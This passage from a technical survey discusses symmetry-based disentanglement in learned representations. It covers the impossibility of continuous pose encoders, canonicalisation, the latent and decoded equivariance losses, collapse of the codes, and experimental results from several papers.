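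Even a perfect result of this type doesn't guarantee disentanglement. If the designer specifies that a step right turns both the sum hand and the difference hand, the known mechanisms again leave only 25 possible encoders, all of them entangled with respect to horizontal and vertical shifts.

### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Researchers who evaluate disentanglement often divide it into three properties. A code is modular if each part carries information about at most one factor, and compact if each factor occupies only one latent dimension. It is explicit if the factors can be recovered from it. For the disc, with columns and rows as the factors:

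| Code | Modular | Compact | Explicit | Disentangled by symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clock hands | yes | no | yes | yes, linearly |
| Sum and difference hands | no | no | yes | no |
| Constant | yes | no | no | only if the encoder need not be injective |

Higgins and colleagues keep modularity and drop compactness, which many earlier methods and scores required. Zhang and Sugiyama also drop compactness. They propose defining disentanglement by modularity and explicitness, and prove that a code with both can be decoded part by part. When a task needs only one factor, we can then safely discard the rest of the code.

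Zhang and Sugiyama's version of explicitness allows any function to recover the factors, while Higgins and colleagues describe the usual requirement as recovery by a linear function. A linear latent action doesn't guarantee linear recovery. For example, the latent action on the clock hand is linear, but the column number is not a linear function of the hand's coordinates. With the code (x, y), the column number can be read off directly, but no matrix can carry out a shift.

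Modularity and the symmetry sense are often equivalent. Suppose that each state is a list of factor values, that the group Gᵢ can change factor i from any value to any other without affecting the rest, that the code is injective, and that its division into parts is fixed in advance. If the other groups leave part i of the code unchanged, then part i depends only on factor i, because those groups can reach every value of the other factors. Conversely, if each part depends only on its own factor, then injectivity means that part i has a different code for each value of factor i. The action of Gᵢ on the factor therefore carries over to part i. Under these assumptions, the group adds nothing to the definition unless the designer also wants a linear action.

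The definitions can disagree when the division of the code into parts is not fixed. Zhang and Sugiyama assume the division is known. In one of their counterexamples, each part contains a full copy of both factors, the row and the column, so the code is explicit but not modular. The same code satisfies Higgins and colleagues' definition, which lets us regroup the copies, putting both copies of the column in one subspace and both copies of the row in the other.

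They can also disagree about properties that the group doesn't change. Suppose the discs are white or grey, and the column hand is twice as long for white discs. Horizontal shifts still turn only the column hand and vertical shifts only the row hand, so the code is disentangled in the symmetry sense. But if brightness counts as a factor, the code is not modular, because the column hand encodes both column and brightness. Shifts don't change a disc's brightness, so a designer who wants brightness kept separate has to require this explicitly.

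## When a continuous encoder cannot isolate a transformation in a subspace

The clock-hand code gives each shift its own subspace, but it only has to describe a single disc. Bouchacourt and colleagues tried to isolate a transformation in a subspace for many different shapes. Their networks failed, and they proved that any continuous encoder would. An encoder is continuous if a small enough change in the image makes only a small change in the code, which is true of nearly all neural networks. The theorem is correct, but it assumes more than Higgins and colleagues' definition requires, and some continuous encoders do satisfy that definition.

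### One digit, ten digits and 2,000 shapes

The first experiments used an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE), CCI-VAE, and β-VAE, which multiplies the usual penalty by a constant. When trained on handwritten 4s at ten evenly spaced angles, all three models mostly learned a single coordinate that rotated the digit. None of the models did this when the data contained all ten digits. Rotating a digit then changed many coordinates at once, and the changes did not lie in any low-dimensional subspace, even one not aligned with the coordinate axes.

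These models are trained without information about which images are rotated copies of which, and they may have needed it. The next model, an autoencoder, had this information. It received an image and a whole number k, and had to output the image rotated by k steps of 36°. Between the encoder and the decoder, a fixed matrix rotated the first two latent coordinates by 36k degrees and left the others unchanged. This worked for some digits but not for others. On 2,000 shapes, each made by joining five random points with straight lines, the network often failed, typically by drawing a stereotyped shape instead of the right one.

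Failed training runs can't show that a task is impossible. Bouchacourt and colleagues say that a larger model trained for longer on more examples might have succeeded, so they turned to a proof.

### The theorem

The theorem says that no continuous encoder can disentangle the action of a finite group on the space of all images with N pixels. The proof splits the code into a pose part f_E(x) and a content part f_I(x), and makes four assumptions:

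1. The pose part is equivariant, so f_E(g·x) = g·f_E(x).
2. The pose part contains nothing about content, so every orbit has the same set of pose codes.
3. The content part is invariant, so f_I(g·x) = f_I(x).
4. The content part identifies the orbit, so images on different orbits have different content codes.

The two parts together must also determine the image. Bouchacourt and colleagues give three arguments, which differ in how much they prove.

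Take a ring of three pixels and the group C3 of its shifts. The three shifted copies of the image (1, 0, 0) have the same content code, so they need three different pose codes. The blank image (0, 0, 0) is its own orbit and has only one pose code. By assumption 2, the two orbits should have the same pose codes, which is impossible. This argument doesn't use continuity, so it also rules out discontinuous encoders.

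The problem extends beyond the blank image to the images near every symmetric image, so the blank image can't be treated as a harmless exception. Rotating an equilateral triangle with a faint mark on one corner by 120° moves the mark to another corner. The two images are nearly the same, but their pose codes must differ. There are only finitely many pose codes, so the distance between these two is at least some fixed C > 0. As the mark fades, the images converge while their pose codes stay at least C apart, so the encoder is discontinuous at the unmarked triangle. If the mark has size ε, the two images are at most 2ε apart, so even an encoder that only handles marked triangles needs a slope of at least C/(2ε).

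**Connectedness.** The general proof has three steps:

1. Take an image whose transformed copies all differ. They share a content code, so they need |G| different pose codes, where |G| is the number of group elements.
2. By assumption 2, every other image has one of these same pose codes, so f_E takes only |G| values.
3. Any image can fade gradually into any other. A continuous function can't jump between separate values along the way, so f_E must be constant. This contradicts step 1.

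Removing the symmetric images doesn't always make such an encoder possible. With three pixels, the symmetric images are the uniform ones, (a, a, a), which form a line in three-dimensional space. Any two other images can be joined by a path that avoids this line, so step 3 still works.

### What the 2018 definition allows

Bouchacourt and colleagues attribute all four assumptions to the definition by Higgins and colleagues, but that definition doesn't include assumptions 2 and 4. It restricts which parts of the code each factor of the group may change, but not what else those parts may contain.

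The Fourier code of three pixels, which consists of the total brightness and a vector that each shift rotates by 120°, shows the difference. The code is linear and invertible, so it is continuous in both directions. With C3 as the only factor, it satisfies the 2018 definition trivially. For a less trivial test, add a second factor that raises or lowers all three pixels by the same amount. This changes the brightness and leaves the vector alone, while shifts do the opposite. The code is therefore disentangled for both factors, but its rotating part still carries content:

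| Image | Brightness | Length of vector | Angle of vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | 6 | 1.73 | 30° |
| (2, 3, 1), its shifted copy | 6 | 1.73 | −90° |
| (3, 2, 1), its mirror image | 6 | 1.73 | −30° |
| (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 0° |
| (2, 2, 2) | 6 | 0 | none |

All five images have the same brightness but lie on four different orbits, so the invariant part doesn't identify the orbit. The vector's length distinguishes some of the orbits, but (3, 1, 2) and its mirror image differ only in angle. Shifts change the angle by multiples of 120°, so angles of 30° and −30° belong to different orbits.

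The contradiction comes from the pose part, which assumption 2 forces to take only finitely many values, and not from assumption 4. If we treat the vector as a complex number, cubing it triples its angle, so turning the vector by 120° leaves the cube unchanged. The brightness and the cube together are therefore invariant. They also identify the orbit, and both are polynomials in the pixels. In an appendix, Bouchacourt and colleagues argue that no differentiable content part can be invariant and identify the orbit near a symmetric image, but their proof compares only first derivatives. It perturbs the image in a direction u, and then in the average of u and its transformed copy. The first derivatives agree, but the second-order terms can differ. For example, the sum of the squared pixels is invariant and takes different values on the two perturbed images.

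### How large the subspace has to be

The theorem doesn't explain why the supervised autoencoder failed, because the length of the vector formed by its two rotating coordinates could encode content. A different argument shows that two coordinates are too few.

Half a turn is one of the ten rotations, and it swaps the 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image in 392 pairs. Take a uniform grey image and add a pattern v in which one pixel of each pair is brighter by exactly as much as the other is darker. Half a turn changes grey + v into grey − v. It also multiplies the two rotating coordinates by −1, so

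f_E(grey − v) = −f_E(grey + v).

The patterns v of a fixed size form a sphere in 392 dimensions. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous function that reverses its sign in this way on a sphere in m dimensions must be zero somewhere if it outputs fewer than m numbers. There are only two rotating coordinates, so both must be zero at some pattern. The corresponding image and its half turn also have the same invariant coordinates, so the encoder gives two different images the same code.

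The same reasoning applies to any linear latent action. A continuous encoder that keeps all the information in such images needs at least 392 latent dimensions in which half a turn reverses the sign. Invertible linear encoders have exactly 392, so making the encoder nonlinear doesn't reduce the number. A transformation can have its own subspace, but for sufficiently varied images that subspace has to be very large. This bound assumes that the encoder must handle all such images. A collection of 2,000 shapes contains no complete sphere of patterns, so a continuous encoder could in principle fit it with two rotating coordinates, provided none of the shapes is symmetric.

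With two factors, the 2018 definition can fail. If a white diagonal stripe runs from the bottom left to the top right of the 5 by 5 grid, shifting it one step right gives the same image as shifting it one step down. The part of the code in the horizontal subspace must not change when the stripe moves down, and the part in the vertical subspace must not change when it moves right, so neither part changes. No encoder that meets the definition, continuous or not, can therefore distinguish the stripe from its shifted copy.

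When a finite group G₁ × G₂ acts linearly on images, the only obstacle is a coincidence like the stripe's, where an element of G₁ and an element of G₂ change an image in the same way. Let Z₁ consist of enough G₂-invariant polynomials to distinguish all the orbits of G₂, and let Z₂ do the same for G₁. If two images have the same code, then some element of G₁ maps the first to the second, and so does some element of G₂. Without such a coincidence, the two images must be the same.

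### Reading out the pose

A pose read-out is a function p that assigns a group element to each input and satisfies p(g·x) = g p(x). It gives every input a standard pose,

c(x) = p(x)⁻¹·x,

which undoes the pose that p reports. Transforming x doesn't change the result, because

c(g·x) = (g p(x))⁻¹·(g·x) = p(x)⁻¹·x = c(x).

A function like c, which maps all inputs on an orbit to one member of that orbit, is called a canonicalisation. If p is continuous, so is c. Conversely, if no input is symmetric, a canonicalisation c determines p, because p(x) is the only group element that takes c(x) to x. If the group is also finite, p is continuous whenever c is, so a continuous pose read-out is equivalent to a continuous choice of standard pose.

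If a finite group has more than one element and acts on connected data without symmetric inputs, no continuous read-out p from the data to the group can satisfy p(g·x) = g p(x). A continuous function from a connected set to a finite one is constant, but g p(x) differs from p(x) unless g is the identity. Assumptions 1 and 2 make the pose part of Bouchacourt and colleagues' code a read-out of this kind.

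The proof also shows that, if the data fall into finitely many separate connected pieces, a continuous read-out exists exactly when no piece contains both an image and one of its transformed copies. Handwritten 4s at ten angles probably form ten such pieces. With all ten digits, a 6 can deform gradually into a 9, which looks like a 6 rotated by half a turn, so the pieces join. This may partly explain why the first experiments worked for one digit and failed for ten.

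When some inputs are symmetric, the map to a standard pose can be continuous even though the read-out of the transformation can't. For example, if the group swaps two pixels, putting the larger value first is a continuous canonicalisation, but the record of whether the pixels were swapped jumps where their values are equal.

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, proved that no continuous canonicalisation exists for two other common cases: reorderings of two or more points in the plane, and rotations of d-dimensional space acting on d or more labelled points (with d at least 2). Rotations need a different proof because a continuous group has paths between its elements.

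No continuous pose read-out p exists for two labelled points in the plane that are not both at the origin. If one did, rotating the pair through a full turn would move p once round the circle. The space of pairs is four-dimensional, so the loop that the pair traces can shrink to a single pair without passing through the origin. The number of times that p goes round the circle can't change as the loop shrinks, yet it would have to fall from one to zero, because p has only one value at a single pair.

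Averaging over a few poses with equal weights doesn't restore continuity either. Dym and colleagues showed that if a finite group acts on data whose asymmetric inputs form a connected set, an equally weighted average is guaranteed to preserve continuity only if it covers the whole group. For 100 points in the plane, that means averaging over all 100! orderings.

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes a weaker requirement, relaxed equivariance, under which the reported pose may differ from the true pose by a symmetry of the input. Any pose is then acceptable for the blank image. The other two arguments still apply, because relaxed equivariance is the same as ordinary equivariance when the input is asymmetric.

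### Distributed operators

Bouchacourt and colleagues' own remedy was to let the latent operator change the whole code. They used a single linear layer as the encoder, another as the decoder, and the shift operator, which is made of copies of the regular representation. The mean squared errors on test images were:

| Data | Two-coordinate block | Shift operator | Shift operator, step unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
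| Shapes, 10 rotations | 0.0208 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Shapes, 10 horizontal shifts | 0.0352 | 0.0052 | 0.0097 |
| Shapes, 10 vertical shifts | 0.0353 | 0.0052 | 0.0115 |
| Digits, 10 rotations | 0.0660 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |
| Digits, 10 horizontal shifts | 0.0838 | 0.0079 | not tested |
| Digits, 10 vertical shifts | 0.0857 | 0.0062 | not tested |

The shift operator did far better throughout, but this may not be evidence about continuity. Bouchacourt and colleagues tried the two-coordinate block with both convolutional and linear networks, and don't say which produced the errors in the table. If the linear network did, the traces of the matrices are enough to rule out success.

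In the last column, the network was trained on pairs of images without labels for the rotation or shift between them. It compared the two images' codes at every possible latent step, and training gave more weight to the steps that matched best. The designer had to supply only the number of steps in a full cycle. One such network represented anticlockwise rotations as clockwise ones, which is an equally valid labelling.

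The errors are larger for shifts than for rotations, perhaps because ten equal whole-pixel shifts can't return a 28-pixel-wide image to its starting position, so a latent cycle of ten would only approximate them. Allowing 21 latent steps reduced the last column's error from 0.0097 to 0.0038 for horizontal shifts and from 0.0115 to 0.0050 for vertical ones. Bouchacourt and colleagues instead suggest that the extra steps give the model useful flexibility because shifts change an image less visibly than rotations do.

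To combine transformations, the network applies one shift operator after another, with a learned linear layer in between. The error on shapes was 0.0047 for five horizontal and five vertical shifts, and 0.0049 when four rotations were added. With five rotations instead of four, the error was 0.0021, even though these transformations don't form the intended finite group. A 72° rotation doesn't turn whole-pixel shifts into whole-pixel shifts. A low error therefore shows that the network can produce the image for each combination, but not that its latent maps compose correctly.

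For a single transformation, distributed operators differ from subspaces partly in how many dimensions they change. The supervised linear model had 800 latent dimensions, and in suitable coordinates the shift operator for ten steps leaves 80 of them fixed and changes the other 720. Half a turn reverses the sign in 400 dimensions, just above the minimum of 392. With horizontal and vertical shifts together, the mixed blocks make the operators distributed in a stronger sense, because no change of coordinates separates the two operators. Dinh and Deny later used shift operators for object recognition, which the next section covers.

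### Latent spaces shaped like the group

A designer can also give the latent space the shape of the group, such as a circle for rotations of the plane. The network outputs a point in the plane, then divides it by its length to put it on the circle. The division fails at the origin, where the encoder is discontinuous. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem by de Haan and Falorsi that such a discontinuity must exist somewhere in the full input space, although it need not affect the data.

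If the data are images of one asymmetric object at every angle, they form a circle themselves, so a continuous encoder with a continuous inverse exists. Esmaeili and colleagues found that training often misses it. They trained each model from 15 random starts and counted the runs that found such an encoder:

| Model | L-shaped block | Teapot | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0 | 6 | 0 |
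| The same, with four times the penalty | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| Several-peaked model, four times the penalty | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| Supervised with the true angles | 15 | 13 | 0 |

Most failures occurred because the curve of outputs, before the division, crossed itself in a figure of eight. This cut the circle of angles into two arcs and put them back in the wrong order. Perfectly gradual training that never merged two images could not repair this or change how many times the codes go round the circle. The several-peaked model gives each image a probability distribution over the circle and uses the highest peak as the code, so the code can jump from one peak to another during training. When both angle and colour varied, this model succeeded in 7 of 15 runs, compared with 1 of 15 for an ordinary variational autoencoder.

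### Several poses for a symmetric object

Marchetti and colleagues assume for their pose-and-content code that no input is symmetric, so each object has its own pose read-out. Whether these read-outs can be combined into a single continuous one depends on how the objects deform into one another.

Pérez Rey, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers*, dropped the assumption that every non-trivial transformation changes the input. For a picture of three identical arrows spaced evenly round a centre, three poses are equally correct, and their network outputs all three as a set. Rotating the picture rotates every pose in the set, so the code is equivariant even though no single pose could be. The designer chooses how many poses the network outputs. Training rewards poses that match between a picture and its rotated copy when the rotation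 is known, and also pulls the poses together so that only as many stay distinct as the symmetry requires.

Pérez Rey and colleagues tested the codes by rotating one code and checking whether its nearest neighbour in a random batch of 20 was the correct one. On pictures of arrows, the success rate rose from 37% with one guess to 88% with five. On everyday objects, it rose from 54% to 92% with four guesses. For a tetrahedron, a cube and an icosahedron, it rose from 12% to 80% with 80 guesses, but the results varied a lot between runs. The method can't handle cones or cylinders, which have infinitely many symmetries.

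Having the network output a set of poses doesn't remove the discontinuity at a symmetric image. A marked triangle has one correct pose and an unmarked one has three, so the smallest correct set jumps from one pose to three when a fading mark disappears. The network could output three poses in both cases, but then its output wouldn't show which corner has the mark. The experiments avoided this problem because they used a few separate objects with no gradual changes between them.

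### Tolerating the jumps

Many tasks need only an invariant output, such as the class of an object, and for these a discontinuous standard pose may be good enough. *LexiCan* (2026) constructs such a pose for every point cloud, including symmetric ones. Dym and colleagues tested a discontinuous method, sorting points from left to right, on handwritten digits that had each been turned into 100 points in random order. Sorting raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 25.5% to 85.6%.

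They also tried averaging over several orderings with weights that vary continuously with the input. For rotations, for example, each point can be aligned in turn with the horizontal axis and given less weight as it approaches the centre, where its direction becomes undefined. On the digits, two such weighted schemes for orderings reached 88.4% and 88.7% with 25 random samples per test image, but about 75% with one sample. On this task, then, the discontinuity lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, and avoiding it took 25 times the computation. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (2024) extends weighting to arbitrary Lie groups (smooth continuous groups, which need not be compact) and shows that it preserves continuity exactly when the distribution of weights changes continuously with the input.

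Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, use the classifier's confidence to choose the pose. To decide whether a picture shows a horse, the method rotates the picture to the angle that gives the highest confidence for "horse". The best angle can jump when two angles tie, but both give the same confidence, so the output stays continuous.

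*When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) studies how canonicalisation affects bounds on the error on new data. The bounds depend on the number of small balls needed to cover the standard poses. Sorting a list of numbers is optimal by this measure. For points in the plane, sorting by one coordinate first makes the number of balls grow exponentially with the number of points, while ordering the points along a space-filling curve keeps the growth polynomial. For a finite group, the worst canonicalisation needs at most |G| times as many balls as the best, so the difference should be modest for small groups. The bounds are upper limits, so the true difference in error could be smaller.

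None of these methods provides a continuous pose. They suit a classifier better than an encoder whose code must also record the pose.

### The looser definition

Bouchacourt and colleagues propose a new definition of disentanglement, which starts with subgroups G₁, …, Gₙ of a group G. Every element of G must be a product g₁g₂…gₙ with one factor from each subgroup, and any two of the subgroups may share only the identity. A code is disentangled if the encoder is equivariant and the model has a latent operator for each subgroup. Each operator may act on the whole code. In the linear version, the operators are matrices.

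The definition adds only a choice of subgroups to equivariance. If an encoder is equivariant to G, restricting the latent action to each subgroup gives the required operators, so every equivariant encoder is disentangled for every permitted choice of subgroups. Under this definition, for example, the sum-and-difference code is disentangled for horizontal and vertical shifts, and so is a random numbering of the disc's 25 images, because both are equivariant. The linear version excludes many codes, but only because it requires a linear action. The definition also allows redundant subgroups. C2 × C2 has three subgroups of two elements, and together they satisfy the definition, although any two would be enough.

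Separate operators for the subgroups have some practical value, since they let a model rotate an object without shifting it. The definition also covers rotations combined with shifts, which don't commute. But Higgins and colleagues wanted separate subspaces so that a later task could ignore parts of the code, and this definition loses that benefit. With a distributed operator, rotation may affect every coordinate, and a classifier that should ignore rotation then has to undo it or compute an invariant from the whole code.

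## Training an encoder when the latent action is fixed in advance

Bouchacourt and colleagues fixed the shift operator before training, so their network only had to learn an encoder and a decoder that suited it. The same procedure works with any group representation ρ that the designer has chosen. (The next section covers methods that learn ρ as well.)

The training data are triples (x, g, y) with y = g·x. As Marchetti and colleagues point out, the designer has to know the group but not how it acts on the data, because the pairs (x, y) are examples of that action. The label g describes only the change from x to y, so a turntable can record a rotation of 30° without anyone deciding which view of an object counts as 0°. Each triple also yields a reversed one, (y, g⁻¹, x), without further data collection.

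The labels have to be accurate. Kim, Hahm and colleagues (2026), in *Equivariant Latent Alignment via Flow Matching under Group Symmetries*, rendered household objects under a light that moved along an arc, and trained an encoder to represent the light's movement as a rotation. When they added errors of up to 10° to a tenth of the training labels, the quality of the predicted images fell from 22.7 to 17.8 decibels, roughly a threefold rise in squared error.

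### The latent loss and the decoded loss

Two losses are standard. With d for the decoder, they are

latent loss = ‖f(g·x) − ρ(g)f(x)‖²

decoded loss = ‖g·x − d(ρ(g)f(x))‖²,

averaged over the triples. The latent loss compares two codes, and the decoded loss compares two images. Kim and colleagues add them with equal weight.

If the latent loss is zero, the equivariance equation holds for every training triple, but the codes may still contain no information. A decoded loss of zero rules this out because different images must then have different codes. If x and y share a code, then d(ρ(g)f(x)) and d(ρ(g)f(y)) are the same image, so g·x = g·y and therefore x = y.

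But a decoded loss of zero doesn't guarantee equivariance. If the triples include the identity, zero loss means d(f(x)) = x for every x, so f(g·x) and ρ(g)f(x) both decode to g·x. The two codes are guaranteed to be equal only if the decoder never maps different codes to the same image. For example, the code for a disc on a ring of five cells could be a clock hand with length 1 at position 0 and length 2 at position 1, and the decoder could use only the hand's angle. After one step from position 0, ρ gives a hand of length 1 at 72°, while the encoder gives one of length 2 at the same angle. Both decode to the right image, so the decoded loss is zero, but the latent loss is 1.

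For generating images this mismatch is harmless. It matters if a later task compares codes directly.

### Collapse and scale

The latent loss fails when used alone. If ρ leaves some vector c unchanged, an encoder that outputs c for every input has a latent loss of zero. Every linear action leaves the zero vector unchanged, so a linear ρ always allows this solution.

Even without collapsing completely, the network can reduce any nonzero loss by shrinking its codes. Suppose the codes have length 1 and the two sides of the equation differ by 0.2, so the loss is 0.04. Dividing every code by 100 reduces the difference to 0.002 and the loss to 0.000004, which is 10,000 times smaller. The error is still 20% of the code's length, so the encoder is no closer to equivariance.

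Adding a decoder rules out constant codes, but the encoder can still shrink its codes. If the encoder divides its codes by 100 and the decoder multiplies its input by 100, the decoded loss stays exactly the same because ρ(g) is linear, while the latent loss falls by a factor of 10,000. A classifier can compensate for shrinking in the same way. Training needs another way to fix the scale, such as normalising the codes or using the penalty in a variational autoencoder.

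Kouzelis, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues (2025), in *EQ-VAE*, tested both losses on SD-VAE, an autoencoder that many image generators use. Its code is a small grid of features, and the chosen latent action rotates or shrinks this grid just as it would an image. They measured reconstruction by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images are more alike. The equivariance errors are squared and divided by the squared length of f(g·x):

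| Training | Reconstruction FID | Error, rotations | Error, scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| With the latent loss added | 117.93 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| With the decoded loss | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

The latent loss gave the lowest equivariance errors but ruined the autoencoder, even though training still included the reconstruction loss. Kouzelis and colleagues attribute this to collapse. The lower errors can't come from the codes shrinking alone, because dividing by the code's length cancels the shrinkage, but they can come from the codes moving towards one non-zero constant. Kouzelis and colleagues report only one weight for the latent loss, 0.1, so a smaller weight might have done less damage.

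A better denominator is the distance that the codes move. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, uses one of this kind for a model that predicts how a scene changes over time. For an encoder, the corresponding ratio is

‖f(g·x) − ρ(g)f(x)‖² / ‖f(g·x) − f(x)‖²,

with the numerator and denominator each summed over many triples. A value of 1 is no better than leaving the code where it was. Shrinking doesn't affect the ratio, and for a constant code it is 0/0, which exposes the collapse.

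Designers can also prevent collapse by having the encoder divide each clock hand by its length. This puts every hand on the unit circle, where a turn moves every point, so no constant hand satisfies the equation. Normalizing protects only the pose. The coordinates that ρ leaves fixed can still collapse, which would give every object the same content.

Negative pairs can keep the content code from collapsing. Pérez Rey and colleagues use the InfoNCE loss, which pulls the content codes of x and g·x together and pushes those of other images away, so that different orbits stay apart. *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) applies a single loss of this type to the whole code. The network has to pick out the correct transformed code from wrong ones, some of which differ in content and others in the transformation, so neither part can collapse without raising the loss.

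A task loss, such as classification loss, is a weaker safeguard because it only requires the encoder to keep information needed for the task. An encoder trained to classify digits can give every 4 the same content.

### Sampling transformations

Kouzelis and colleagues drew scale factors between 0.25 and 1, and rotations of 90°, 180° or 270°. They avoided other angles, which leave artefacts in the corners. They used the identity instead in half of the training steps to preserve ordinary reconstruction. Changing this share to 30% or 70% made little difference.

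The choice of transformations mattered more. Their aim was to make the codes easier for an image generator to learn, so they also measured the FID of generated images:

- with the original codes, it was 43.5;
- with rotations alone, it was 41.2;
- with scaling alone, it was 35.8;
- with both, it was 34.1.

Training the autoencoder for the same length of time with its original objective left the figure at 43.5, so the gain came from the new loss. Scaling the two axes by different amounts improved the figure further, to 33.2, but made reconstruction slightly worse than in the original autoencoder.

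A few transformations per input may be enough to monitor equivariance during training. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) studies networks whose correct output rotates with the input. We can rotate an input in several ways, undo each rotation in the output, and average the results. The mean squared error is the squared error of this average plus the variance of the results, and the variance is the part due to failed equivariance. On three-dimensional molecular tasks, five to ten rotations gave a stable estimate of both parts. If the variance is only a small share of the error, giving the equivariance loss more weight is unlikely to help much.

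### Circular latent spaces

*Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues, 2022) introduces LSBD-VAE, a variational autoencoder with circular latent spaces built in. The encoder normalises its output so that each factor of the group that acts by rotation has its own unit circle. For data with two such factors, the latent space has two circles. For collections of rotating objects, it has one circle for the angle and five ordinary coordinates for the object's identity.

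Training alternates between unlabelled images and labelled batches x₁, …, x_M, where x_m = g_m·x₁. If z_m is the code of x_m, then undoing each transformation should always give the same code. The action term measures how far the results are from agreement:

(1/M) Σ ‖ρ(g_m)⁻¹z_m − z̄‖²,

where z̄ is the average of the undone codes, rescaled to length 1.

Suppose that x₂ is x₁ after a 90° turn, and that the encoder puts the hand for x₁ at 10° and the hand for x₂ at 140°. Undoing the turn moves the second hand to 50°. The average direction is then 30°, each hand is 20° away from it, and the action term is 0.12. The decoder receives hands at 30° and 120° instead of the encoder's 10° and 140°, so on labelled batches it receives only codes that obey ρ exactly. For a pair of images with a small error, the action term is about a quarter of the latent loss.

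Tonnaer and colleagues tested the model on three sets of 4,096 images. Each set contains every combination of 64 values of two factors: the two coordinates of a white square that wraps round the edges, or the colour and angle of an arrow or an aeroplane. They scored the codes with a measure of linear disentanglement that a later section defines, on which 0 is perfect. These are averages over ten runs:

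| Images | Best model without labelled transformations | 256 labelled pairs | 512 pairs | 768 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Arrow | 1.01 | 1.48 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Aeroplane | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Good scores therefore required labels on 25% of the images for the square, 37.5% for the arrow and 12.5% for the aeroplane. With fewer labels, results varied a lot between runs. On the arrow, 256 pairs improved the score only slightly, from 1.63 without labels to 1.48.

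Labels take even less effort to collect if an agent records its own movements. Tonnaer and colleagues also trained on 50 paths of 100 images, where each step turned one factor by about 17° in either direction. The scores were 0.005 for the square, 0.016 for the arrow and 0.185 for the aeroplane, so the encoder could learn the whole circle from small steps.

All the images in each of these sets lie on a single orbit, so the results don't show how many labels a varied collection would need. The model also worked on varied collections, but with every image labelled. It scored 0.04 on 626 aeroplane models, against 0.13 for the best other method, and 0.11 on photographs of 100 household objects, against 0.40. The last section showed that two rotating coordinates are too few for sufficiently varied images, but these collections are small enough that a continuous encoder could in principle fit them.

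On the arrows, giving the action term a weight of 1 made training unstable, while weights from 10 to 10,000 worked about equally well. On the collections of objects, weights as high as 10,000 could harm reconstruction, so Tonnaer and colleagues used a weight of 1.

### Training on part of the range

LSBD-VAE's training images covered the whole of each circle. Dinh and Deny asked whether a latent operator could help with transformations missing from the training data. They coloured handwritten digits blue and placed them on random black-and-white checkerboards, leaving out the 9s because a rotated 6 looks like one. The digits could rotate in ten steps of 36°, or shift with wraparound in 14 steps of two pixels. The background stayed still, so the encoder had to learn to ignore it.

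The encoder was a single linear layer with 70 outputs. The fixed operator was Bouchacourt and colleagues' shift operator, with blocks of size 10 for rotations and 14 for shifts. The learned operator was a 70 by 70 matrix A that started as a random orthogonal matrix. Training penalised the distance between A⁷⁰ and the identity. Dinh and Deny describe the exponent 70 as a loose upper bound on the cycle length.

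Each training step used two transformed copies of a digit. The network encoded both, undid the known transformations in the latent space, and compared the resulting codes. When the operator is orthogonal, this comparison equals the latent loss. There was no decoder, but a small classifier was trained to predict the digit from one of these codes, which prevented complete collapse.

The training data contained only rotations up to 72° and shifts up to four pixels, in either direction. At test time, either the researchers supplied the true transformation or the model had to infer it. To infer it, the model undid every possible transformation in turn and chose the one whose result lay closest to any of 2,000 reference codes, which came from images with known poses. The table gives the lowest accuracy for any amount of transformation outside the training range:

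| Operator | Vertical shifts | Horizontal shifts | Rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 28.3% | 25.2% |
| Fixed, transformation given | 95.6% | 92.3% | 95.6% |
| Fixed, transformation inferred | 93.6% | 89.6% | 85.8% |
| Learned, transformation given | 94.6% | 83.6% | 95.3% |
| Learned, transformation inferred | 91.3% | 71.7% | 85.6% |

Without an operator, the same network reached 83% for vertical shifts, 89% for horizontal shifts and 79% for rotations inside the training range, but fell almost to chance for large vertical shifts. The operators removed most of this drop, except that the learned operator lost about 20 percentage points on horizontal shifts at the far end of the range when it had to infer the shift.

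For rotations, the model chose the right angle 72% of the time but named the digit correctly 87% of the time, so some wrong angles still led to the right digit. With only 100 reference codes, these figures fell to 54% and 76%.

The operator explains only part of the extrapolation. If A is right for one step, A⁵ is right for five, but the encoder must still give the correct code for an image that has moved five steps, and it saw no such images in training. Dinh and Deny acknowledge that there is no theory of how far equivariance extends beyond the training range. Horizontal shifts may have been harder because handwritten digits are taller than they are wide. Small sideways shifts seldom bring a digit to the left or right edge, so the encoder's weights there get little training.

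They also trained the network on purely horizontal and purely vertical shifts, then tested whether it could recognise digits shifted in both directions. Accuracy stayed high for most combinations with either operator, and dropped quickly without one. The model always received the true shifts in this experiment. With 14 positions per axis, training on single shifts needs 28 cases, while training on every combination, as Bouchacourt and colleagues' method did, needs 196.

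The experiments used simple digits and a linear encoder, and Dinh and Deny note that nobody has shown that such operators work outside the training range on large, complex data sets. They don't know how many layers should come before the operator for transformations such as rotation in depth, or what form the operator should take. Their search for the transformation also slows as the number of possible transformations and reference codes grows.

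### Correcting the codes after training

Even with both losses, the two sides of the equivariance equation, ρ(g)f(x) and f(g·x), rarely match exactly. Kim and colleagues trained encoders like those of Koyama and colleagues, in which the latent action consists of fixed irreducible blocks. The images looked faithful, but the two sides differed, and the gap grew with the angle of rotation.

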